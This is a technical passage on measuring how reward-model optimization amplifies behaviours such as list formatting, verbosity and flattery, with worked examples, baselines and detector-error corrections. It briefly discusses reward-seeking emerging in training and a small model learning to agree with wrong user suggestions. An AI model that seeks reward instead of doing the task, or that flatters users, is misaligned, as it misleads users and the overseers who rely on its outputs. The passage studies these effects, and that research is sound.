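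This holds if no two responses have the same reward. In the running example, all responses with lists tie with one another, so one has to calculate the rate directly. The winner lacks a list only if all N draws lack one. For N = 16, the probability of that is 0.8¹⁶, or 3%, so the winner again contains a list 97% of the time. The rate is 36% for N = 2 and 59% for N = 4.

The best-of-16 result does not depend on the size of the gap. If the gap shrank from 0.5 to 0.05, which corresponds to a preference of only 51%, the KL-penalized policy at η = 10 would use lists 29% of the time instead of 97%. Best-of-16 would still use them 97% of the time, because a response with a list would still outscore every response without one.

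### When rewards vary within the groups

That result depends on rewards being constant within each group. Responses also differ in accuracy, clarity and other qualities that affect the reward. If the rewards in both groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between the means is still 0.5, best-of-16 produces lists 37% of the time, because many of the highest scores now come from these other qualities.

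The KL-penalized optimum at η = 10 remains at 97%, because the same variation in both groups multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor. But that policy's average response would score about ten standard deviations above the base policy's average, and such responses would never be sampled in training. An η of about 1.7 gives the same rate as best-of-16. So when rewards vary for many reasons, a policy has to move much further from its starting point before a small gap dominates its behaviour.

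Unequal variation in reward can even cause optimization to make lists rarer, despite their higher mean reward. Suppose every response with a list has a reward of 0.5. Of the responses without lists, 1% are excellent, with a reward of 2, and the rest score just below zero, so that the group's mean is 0 and the gap is still 0.5. As η increases, the rate of lists first rises, to 28% at η = 1 and 31% at η = 2. It then falls back to its starting 20% just below η = 3 and to 1% at η = 5, and lists have practically disappeared by η = 10. This happens because the exponential gives the rare excellent responses so much weight that the others contribute almost nothing. Best-of-16, with the same base policy and rewards, would raise the rate to 86%, because sixteen draws include an excellent response without a list only 12% of the time.

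Strong optimization can also make an undesirable behaviour more common even when responses that show it score worse on average. Shapira and colleagues point out that this can happen if a few of those responses have extremely high rewards. The gap in mean reward therefore indicates the direction of change only under weak optimization. Under strong optimization, the direction depends on which group has the highest-scoring responses, and a sample of a few dozen may not include any of them.

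### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

To trace a gap back to the annotators, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response shows the behaviour and the other does not. Only these pairs can raise the rewards of one group relative to the other. Their mixed-pair statistic for the Bradley-Terry model is

B(x) = average of log [P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)]

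where y₁ is a random response with the behaviour and y₀ a random response without it, both from the base policy. If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, each of these log-odds equals r(y₁) − r(y₀). Their average is then the reward gap itself. For a wider family of choice models, a theorem guarantees that the statistic and the gap at least have the same sign.

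The statistic averages log-odds, so it can disagree with a simple count of wins. Suppose one in ten responses without lists is good enough to beat a response with a list 99% of the time, and the list wins 60% of the time against the rest. Annotators then choose the list in 54% of mixed pairs. But the statistic is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins, so weak optimization would make lists slightly rarer. Counting how often the longer or more agreeable response won in a preference dataset can therefore give the wrong direction for the change in behaviour.

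The count can also be misleading because the statistic concerns responses that the base policy would give, and a dataset of upvoted forum answers, for example, may contain quite different ones. Balancing the dataset's topics does not necessarily help. If annotators prefer responses that agree with the user, the statistic will be positive on prompts from both sides of a political question, and a reward model can learn to favour agreement from either set of prompts.

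Real choices need not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. For such cases there is a weaker guarantee:

reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choice probabilities on mixed pairs, which all lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.5 and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the gap is guaranteed to be positive if the average error is below 4.5 percentage points. The guarantee is weakest where annotators are nearly unanimous, so if the probabilities range from 1% to 99%, it holds only for an average error below half a percentage point.

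### Behaviours that accompany good answers

A reward gap can also exist when neither the annotators nor the reward model favours the behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever its format. The base policy answers correctly half the time and uses lists in 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so its overall rate of list use is 20%, as before. Of the answers with lists, 75% are correct, compared with 44% of those without, so the reward gap is 0.31. Training will make lists more common because it makes correct answers more common.

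This qualifies the claim by Shapira and colleagues that an amplified bias must come from the learned reward, because the gap depends on both the reward and the base policy's tendencies. In this case, collecting better comparisons would not change the gap.

Strong optimization helps distinguish a reward model that favours lists themselves from one that favours correct answers, which contain lists more often. At η = 1, the rate of lists in the correctness example is 25%, and a bonus of 0.31 for every list would produce the same rate. At η = 10, the bonus would raise the rate to 85%, while in the correctness example it stops at 30%, the base policy's rate among correct answers. A more direct check is to compare the scores of two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they contain a list.

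Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied such cases in reinforcement learning and call the behaviours hitchhiker traits. They use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a single training step, it reads

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in a response, and ω is the factor by which the step changed that response's probability. If one substitutes exp(η r) / Z for ω, this becomes the covariance identity above. But ω can be whatever the step actually did, so the equation applies to real training that never reaches an optimum.

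The first test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on each response's hidden quality, which was correlated either positively or negatively with the trait. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

In a second test, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included someone's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, then measured whether the model followed wrong ones. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong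 suggestion, and at 50% one run of three did. A control model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the arithmetic was learnable.

Following a suggestion that is usually right earns reward, so this behaviour was a shortcut to correct answers and did not merely accompany them. Still, the model ended up agreeing with nearly anything, even though the reward function did not explicitly reward agreement.

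The estimates from the Price equation differed from the measured changes by less than 0.016 on average. Close agreement is expected because the equation is an identity and must hold if the sampling is good enough. It explains a change after the fact but, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, does not forecast one. Runs with the same settings had opposite outcomes. In a third experiment, the researchers tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity while it trained on arithmetic word problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward generally indicated whether it would rise or fall, but most of this movement occurred within the first three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve afterward.

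### What actual training adds

Shapira and colleagues derive their results by assuming that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and can represent any scoring rule. In their test, which used best-of-N sampling on prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, the rate of agreement moved in the direction the reward gap predicted.

With limited data, the reward model's errors pass through the same exponential as the annotators' preferences, so chance alone can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose that annotators have no preference about lists, and that the reward model estimates the gap from 400 mixed pairs, with a standard error of about 0.1. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the optimal policy at η = 10 uses lists 40% of the time instead of 20%. If it is one standard error too low, the policy uses them 8% of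 the time.

Training can also fall short of the optimum by making a behaviour rarer when it should become more common. According to the formula, any behaviour that raises the reward becomes more common, however rare it was, but a training algorithm can only reinforce responses it has sampled. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), an agent could open chests with a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer when the key failed. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the model's initial training data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to use it. When the switch was much rarer, reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

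*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, deals with one trait, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of about the task. It led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if the base policy rarely reasons this way.

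The covariance between a behaviour and reward suggests why a small reward gap can have a large effect. A trick that works in one environment correlates with reward only there, whereas a general strategy such as reward-seeking can gain a little reward in every environment. If this carries over to learned rewards, a behaviour with a small reward gap on every kind of prompt could spread further than one with a large gap on a few. An evaluation on a narrow set of prompts would then miss this difference in spread.

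## Setting up the measurement: behaviour, baseline, scale and error

Metrics from fairness research measure the link between a group and an outcome, such as women and cooking, so they can easily miss a behaviour that grows equally on every kind of prompt. Verbosity, for example, is an overall level that is not tied to any group.

### Levels and links

One can create groups by sorting the prompts. Suppose half ask for technical help and half for personal advice. The base policy uses a bulleted list in 30% of its technical answers and 20% of its advice, and training raises these rates to 60% and 50%. The directional metric counts a rise as amplification where lists were already more common than average, and as a reduction where they were less common. The technical prompts therefore contribute +.30 and the advice prompts −.30, which average to a score of zero, although lists are now more than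 twice as common. If the technical rate had risen to 62%, the score would have been .01.

With two groups like these, the directional score is half the difference between their changes. If the groups are equally large, the overall shift is half the sum. A reader can use both numbers to work out the change in each group. From the directional score alone, a reader can't distinguish a policy that doubled its use of lists from one that changed nothing.

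The overall shift usually matters more for length and formatting. For refusals, the link between refusing and the harmfulness of the request matters at least as much, because developers want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

The measurement also needs a rule for recognizing the behaviour. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted tokens for length and used a yes-or-no flag for list formatting. An average length should come with the median or a few percentiles, because a few very long responses can raise the average as much as if responses had generally become longer.

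The settings for generating responses have to stay the same before and after training, and a limit on length can hide the change being measured. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, average length was exactly 256 tokens under three different settings. This suggests that the responses had hit a limit, which would have hidden any further growth.

### One model, four baselines

A test in *Directional Bias Amplification* shows most clearly how much the baseline matters. Wang and Russakovsky used FitBERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences, to measure the link between occupations and pronouns. They had no correct answers to compare the model's answers with, so they tried several baselines.

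| Baseline | Predicting the pronoun from the occupation | Predicting the occupation from the pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally likely | +.137 ± .023 | +.008 ± .005 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally likely | +.091 ± .015 | +.006 ± .004 |
| English Wikipedia | +.037 ± .031 | .000 ± .004 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −.125 ± .003 | −.009 ± .005 |

In the three rows that use two pronouns, the model's outputs were identical and only the baseline differed, yet the score for pronouns fell from +.137 to −.125. FitBERT amplified the link between gender and occupation compared with an equal split, but by little more than the margin of error compared with Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. It weakened the link compared with the actual workforce.

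Wang and Russakovsky warn that the negative score does not mean FitBERT is free of bias. FitBERT favoured "he" across occupations, which strengthened the stereotype for some and weakened it for others, and the effects roughly cancelled out. The metric measures links between gender and occupation, so the overall shift again did not show up in the score.

### What each baseline is for

For a language model trained against a learned reward, five baselines are worth considering.

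| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| The data's rate | Is the behaviour more common in the policy's responses than in the training examples? |
| The reward model's pairwise preference | Does the reward model favour the behaviour, and how strongly? |
| The base policy's rate | How much did optimization change the behaviour? |
| Human preference | Does the model favour the behaviour more than people do? |
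| Preference matching | Does the policy give each response as often as people's preferences warrant? |

The rate in the data is the closest equivalent of the fairness baseline. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used it on survey questions that two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and trained three language models on these sets in five ways. One way used only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the example answers. The others added DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both.

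On questions covered in training, all five routes produced models more lopsided than their data. Supervised fine-tuning did this without any reward to maximize, and the two routes that ended in reinforcement learning amplified the imbalance least. A model that exceeds the rate in its data therefore does not prove that optimization against a reward caused the excess.

Recording only a model's most probable answer can create part of such an excess, because a model that gives one option a probability of 60% will then seem to choose it every time. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, and the amplification remained. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

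The data's rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of technical and advice prompts, and lists appear in 40% of the chosen responses to technical prompts but only 10% of those to advice prompts. The dataset's overall rate is 25%. If 90% of the test prompts were technical, a policy that exactly reproduced the rate for each type of prompt would use lists 37% of the time, which would look like an amplification of 12 points. Reweighting the dataset to match the test set's mix of prompts before computing its rate corrects this.

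The base policy's rate avoids this problem because both policies can answer the same prompts. It is the right main baseline for measuring what optimization did. The covariance formula also starts from this rate, so one can check the measured change against the predicted one. However, one can't tell from this baseline whether the base policy already produced too many lists.

### A preference of 62% and a rate of 62%

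A reward model that favours lists by 0.5 prefers a response with a list to one without 62% of the time. How often a faithful policy would use lists also depends on how many plausible responses have no list, so the share need not be 62%, and a higher share does not necessarily show amplification.

Preference matching makes the connection between the two precise. According to Xiao and colleagues, a policy matches preferences if

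π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses to the prompt. With only two possible responses, a preference of 62% does translate into a rate of 62%. Now suppose that a prompt has five possible responses, and that only one contains a list. People still prefer it to any single alternative 62% of the time, but it competes with four of them. A policy that matched preferences would choose it 1.65 / (1.65 + 4) = 29% of the time. A policy with a rate of 62% would be using lists twice as often as preferences warrant.

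Standard RLHF generally misses this target because the base policy's odds carry over into the trained policy. Even at η = 1, it would match preferences only if the base policy assigned all responses equal probability.

Real base policies are far from that. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two models and found that the base policy usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Base odds this extreme can outweigh the reward model's preferences, which is how preference collapse occurs. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family doesn't help, because the base odds still affect the result. However, extreme odds between two responses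 don't imply an extreme behaviour rate, because a rate adds up the probabilities of very many responses.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. The two accounts are compatible, because the outcomes with the highest reward dominate when η is large, and those most likely under the base policy dominate when η is small. The paper's remedy makes each outcome's frequency proportional to its reward rather than to the exponential of its reward. This target is not well defined for rewards learned from comparisons, because adding a constant to every reward would change the proportions but not the preferences.

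Matching preferences also has side effects. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to all possible responses, the small model OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text, apparently because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model does not reliably score them low. They then applied matching only to responses that the base policy considered likely enough. This corrected one bias but made the answers longer. On Llama-2-7B, at the setting that best matched preferences for η = 1, they averaged 254 tokens, compared with 108 under standard RLHF, probably because the formula gives every response the same initial weight and there are far more possible long responses than short ones.

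We should therefore expect a gap between a policy and a human target even when nothing has gone wrong in training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) splits such a gap into the part that comes from limited data and imperfect training and the distance between the human target and the best policy for the chosen objective. More data would not remove the second part.

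### People as the baseline

Researchers can compare reward models directly with people if both evaluate the same pairs of responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ mainly in one feature. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. The models they tested scored the version with more structure, such as a numbered list, higher 89.5% of the time, and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time.

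People largely shared the reward models' preference for structure, even though it looks like by far the stronger bias when measured against a neutral 50%. Reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, fewer than for any other feature, but on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Someone who first corrected the feature furthest from 50% would therefore start with the one on which reward models and people agreed most.

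Human preference is the baseline to use if the worry is that the reward model misrepresents people. It is a poor guide to how often a behaviour should occur, since a 62% preference for a behaviour doesn't imply that it should occur 62% of the time.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

Measuring the change from the base policy baseline also requires a unit. Each row of this table shows a rise of 8 percentage points.

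| Change | Difference | Ratio of rates | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 8 points | 5.0 | 1.69 |
| 50% to 58% | 8 points | 1.16 | 0.32 |
| 90% to 98% | 8 points | 1.09 | 1.69 |

The difference is the easiest to understand, because it is the extra share of responses in which users will see the behaviour. The ratio makes changes in rare behaviours stand out, but it depends on whether one counts the responses that show the behaviour or those that don't. If the share of responses with lists rises from 90% to 98%, the ratio is 1.09, but the share without lists falls from 10% to 2%, a factor of five.

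Log-odds treat a behaviour and its absence symmetrically. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a behaviour by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average exp(η r) with the behaviour to the average without it. The change in log-odds is therefore log(m₁/m₀), which doesn't depend on the base rate. If the behaviour adds a constant amount to the reward, this change equals η times the reward gap. With a gap of 0.5 and η = 2, a rate of 1% rises to 2.7%, a rate of 20% to 40%, and a rate of 90% to 96%. The rates rise by 1.7, 20 and 6 percentage points, but the log-odds rise by 1 in each case.

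Comparing changes in percentage points can mislead when base rates differ, because a rate near 100% has little room to grow and weak optimization adds few points to a rate near zero. The amplification score of Liu and colleagues has this limitation because it subtracts the data's proportion from the model's. The score can't exceed 0.1 when the data's proportion is 90%, but it can reach 0.4 when the proportion is 60%. A lower score at 90% therefore doesn't mean that training amplified the imbalance less.

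Log-odds are infinite if a behaviour never occurs in the sample, and the usual fix of adding half a case to each count makes the result depend heavily on the sample size. If none of 500 responses is a refusal, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and reporting that upper limit is better than reporting a log-odds figure.

The measured change also depends on whether one averages before or after converting to log-odds. If one prompt has a base rate of 1% and another has 90%, and the log-odds of each rise by 1, the average rate goes from 45.5% to 49.4%. Converting those two averages to log-odds gives a change of only 0.16. One should compute the change in log-odds for groups of similar prompts and then average, or at least state the order of the two steps.

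### Change per unit of KL divergence

None of these units accounts for how far the policy has moved from the base policy. One policy may produce more lists than another only because it was optimized further. Values of η are not comparable between reward models, but the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy can be measured in every run, so one option is to divide the change by that divergence.

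In the running example, where lists start at 20% and add 0.5 to the reward, that gives the following.

| η | Rate of lists | KL divergence | Points per unit of KL | Points per square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.024 | 384 | 59 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.109 | 187 | 62 |
| 10 | 97% | 1.45 | 53 | 64 |

The reward model is the same in every row, yet the change per unit of KL divergence falls by a factor of seven. Under weak optimization, the change in the rate is proportional to η, while the divergence grows with η², so dividing by the divergence makes the weakest optimization look the most biased. Dividing by the square root of the divergence works much better here, and Gao and colleagues used that square root as the horizontal axis when they plotted rewards.

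Even the square root of the divergence is not a universal unit, because the policy in this example changes only its use of lists, while a real policy also changes its tone, vocabulary and accuracy, which adds to the divergence. The safest comparison is between the behaviour rates of two runs at the same divergence, or between whole curves drawn from checkpoints saved during training. The report should also state whether the divergence is a total per response or an average per token, since totals tend to grow with length.

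### A detector that makes mistakes

A program can count tokens without error, but it takes a classifier or a language model to recognize flattery or a refusal. Suppose that a behaviour rises from 2% to 10%. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it recognizes 90% of the responses that show the behaviour, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The measured rates are

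- before training: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%
- after training: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

A fivefold rise now looks like a twofold one. The difference shrinks less, from 8 points to 6.8, because the false alarms add to both rates. The change in log-odds falls from 1.69 to 0.78.

For rarer behaviours, false alarms can make up most of the detections. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of the detections wrong.

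If the error rates are known, a correction from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen formula, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rate before training, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. The error rates are uncertain too, because they come from a sample of human-labelled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With 2,000 responses per policy and 200 labelled examples, half of them with the behaviour, the paper's variance formula gives roughly 2% ± 5 points before training and 10% ± 5 points after. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false alarm rate. Under the paper's rule for allocating labels, the labelled sample for the base policy should contain about ten times as many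 responses without the behaviour as with it.

The change is much more certain than either rate. If the detector makes the same errors on both policies, the false alarms cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the estimated rise is 8 points with a margin of about 2.3.

If a detector finds nothing, no correction can recover the true rate from its results alone. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges that missed most of the faults in a customer-facing system, points out that a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless separate human labels are available.

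### Errors that change with the policy

Training can also change how often the detector errs. Suppose a keyword detector raises false alarms on 5% of the base policy's responses, and on 10% of the trained policy's because these are longer and contain more words that might trigger it. If the true rate stays at 2%, the measured rate still rises from 6.7% to 11.6%, and the researchers report a false increase of about 5 points.

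Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the size of this error. For each condition, the bias is

b = false alarm rate × (1 − true rate) − miss rate × true rate

and the measured difference between two conditions is wrong by the difference between their biases. Crayton's conditions were prompts, but the same algebra holds for a base policy and a trained one.

In the experiment, researchers asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then followed up with different degrees of pressure. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) was high, at .916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt conditions. The samples were too small to establish that the true rates differed.

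The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. In the scorer's ratings, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. With a more careful rater, the rise was 2.3 points and might have been zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. The more careful rater was itself a language model, so this difference shows how much two automatic methods disagree, not how far the scorer was from the truth.

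The natural remedy is to correct each condition separately, but this requires many labels. With 48 labelled responses per condition, one of Crayton's corrected differences had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. It is better to have careful raters label both policies' responses to the same prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which, and compare the difference they find between the policies with the automatic one. The prompts should be a random sample. In Crayton's data, 67% of the scorer's detections under the neutral prompt were correct in a sample weighted towards difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced one.

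Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the behaviour is more common in the test responses than in the labelled ones, provided that the detector's error rates are the same in both. They acknowledge that length and style can affect a judge's decisions. Policy optimization changes these features, so error rates estimated on the base policy's responses should be checked before they are applied to the trained policy's.

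### When the judge shares the bias

Language models also often judge overall quality, and they may share the reward model's biases. In the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial language models preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, found a bias towards longer responses of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in language models.

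If such a judge compares the base policy with a more flattering trained policy, it can score the extra flattery as better quality. Correcting for a known bias helps only if the correction suits the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards wordiness varied between model families, so a correction developed for one might not work for another.

Asking a yes-or-no question about a defined behaviour depends less on taste than asking which response is better. Researchers can check the answers against human labels, and they can measure length and detect lists without a judge. If they also want to know whether the change did harm, they should have people compare at least some of the responses.

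### More than one training run

A confidence interval over prompts describes a single trained policy. It doesn't capture the variation between training runs, which differ by chance in the order of the data and the sampled responses. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same accuracy reward, changing only the random seed. A measure of how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning came out at +.046, −.070 and +.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so any single run would have supported a confident conclusion, but the sign of that conclusion would have depended on the seed.

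Variation between seeds is less likely to obscure a large effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five fine-tuned models that differed only in their seeds. In the most extreme group, the harmfulness score ranged from .73 to .82, but fine-tuning had raised harmfulness substantially in every case.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated that confirming a difference of 6.3 points in accuracy would take about 11 runs per condition, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. These estimates were shaky because they relied on three runs, whose standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

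Some behaviours vary less than accuracy does. In the same three runs, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, while the average length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. That range of about 15% is still enough to hide a modest change in length. For the image classifiers in *Directional Bias Amplification*, the amplification score varied while accuracy held steady, so finding that one measure is stable is not evidence that another is.

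Few teams can afford 40 runs of a large model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instead repeated a single setting five times, each with a different sample of training documents. The researchers chose the setting that had varied most in earlier work, so the variation they measured is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. That variation comes only from the choice of documents, and other sources of chance could add to it.

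Within each run, the interval has to respect the grouping of responses by prompt. Ten responses to each of 200 prompts carry less information than 2,000 responses to different prompts. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 360 independent ones. A bootstrap handles this together with the detector's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one for an automatic judge of scientific reviews. Adapted to prompts, it goes as follows:

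1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keep both policies' responses to each.
2. Draw new values for the detector's sensitivity and specificity, within the uncertainty of the labelled sample.
3. Correct both rates and subtract.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, similarly resamples the test tasks and the labelled examples together.

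### A minimum report

Anyone who reports that optimization amplified a behaviour should give at least:

- the rule for recognizing the behaviour, the source of the prompts, and the settings for generating responses;
- the base policy's rate and the trained policy's rate on the same prompts, overall and for each relevant group of prompts;
- any other baseline used, with rates compared only with rates and pairwise preferences only with pairwise preferences;
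- the change in percentage points and in log-odds, and the KL divergence from the base policy;
- the detector's false alarms and misses, counted separately for each policy;
- the result of every training run, and an interval that covers both prompts and runs.

With invented figures, such a report might state that the share of responses containing lists rose from 20% to 41%, or by 1.0 in log-odds, at a KL divergence of 12 per response. The rise was 22 percentage points on technical prompts and 20 on requests for advice. The detector wrongly flagged 1% of each policy's responses and missed almost no lists. Three training runs ended at 36%, 41% and 46%. The 95% interval for their average, based only on the spread between runs, is about 29% to 53%, which is clearly above the starting 20% but too wide to show precisely how large the increase is.

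## Verbosity followed through data, reward model and policy

*A Long Way to Go*, the early study by Singhal and colleagues, measured length at all three stages: data, reward model and policy. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B, a small language model, on three sets of comparisons:

- WebGPT: 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, with human judgments;
- Stack: 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with upvotes as the judgments;
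- RLCD: 40,000 pairs of conversational responses, where the loser came from a model with an instruction such as to be unhelpful.

They trained one policy per dataset with PPO, at an optimization strength η of 25, and compared each policy with its base policy on 500 new prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
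| Correlation between length and learned reward | .72 | .55 | .67 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Growth factor | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The correlations are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. This excludes differences that arise only because some questions call for longer answers.

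### The least biased data, the longest answers

Longer responses won most often in RLCD and least often in WebGPT, yet the WebGPT policy's responses grew the most. How often longer responses won was therefore a poor guide to which policy's responses would grow most.

Part of the reason is that test responses were capped at 256 tokens. The Stack policy started at 203, so it could grow by only about a quarter. Its final average shows that nearly every response reached the cap, and without one it might have overtaken WebGPT. The cap also affects the WebGPT figure. WebGPT's training responses stopped at 156 tokens, but the finished policy averaged 230 when the test allowed more, which suggests it had learned to keep writing until cut off.

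The cap can't explain RLCD, which had plenty of room and reached only 94 tokens. The covariance formula suggests another reason. If length and reward follow a joint normal distribution, the optimal policy's mean length rises by

η × correlation × spread of rewards × spread of lengths

where the spreads are standard deviations among the base policy's responses to a prompt. RLCD's base responses are short, so their lengths probably vary by fewer tokens, and a similar correlation would then add fewer tokens. The paper does not report these spreads. The correlations do rank the datasets in the same order as the growth factors, but with three datasets that would happen by chance one time in six.

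The measurements at different stages also can't be subtracted from one another, because the first row is a share of choices, the second is a correlation, and the others are token counts. A correlation doesn't show how much more reward a longer answer gets, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

Verbosity bias could be measured in log-odds per 100 extra tokens at all three stages. In the data, this is how much the log-odds of winning rise as a response gets longer than its rival. In the reward model, it is the slope of reward against length among responses to one prompt. In the policy, it is the slope of log(π/π₀) against length, divided by η, because at the optimum this log-ratio equals η times the reward plus a constant. All three slopes would have to come from similar responses. The published figures are not enough to calculate them. For example, converting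 a win rate to a value per token requires knowing how much the lengths in each pair differed.

### Non-length reward gain

PPO raised the average reward on all three datasets. To see how much of the increase came with longer responses, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses from the base and trained policies into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the base policy's mean reward from the trained policy's. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket.

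Here is an example with two buckets and 100 responses from each policy:

| | Base policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 80, mean reward 0 | 20, mean reward 0.1 |
| Long responses | 20, mean reward 1 | 80, mean reward 1.1 |
| Overall mean reward | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The reward rose by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each bucket, so the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 arose because 60 responses moved from the short bucket to the long one.

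On WebGPT, the non-length gain was 0.02 out of 0.82, or 2%. It was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the cap limited what length could contribute. The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because the two WebGPT policies' responses differed so much in length that few buckets contained both. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the policies closer together. The non-length share rose to 15%, so most of the gain was still associated with length.

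The measure counts any increase in reward that comes with added length as a length gain, even if the response earned it by using 20 more tokens to state a relevant fact. A low non-length share therefore does not show that the extra text was padding.

### Rewarding length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response has the target length L. Simulated annotators then compared each policy's responses with the base policy's.

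| Win rate against the base policy (mean tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight base responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On this test, reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that ignores content. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the experiment as the clearest case of an apparent improvement in quality that is mostly an increase in length.

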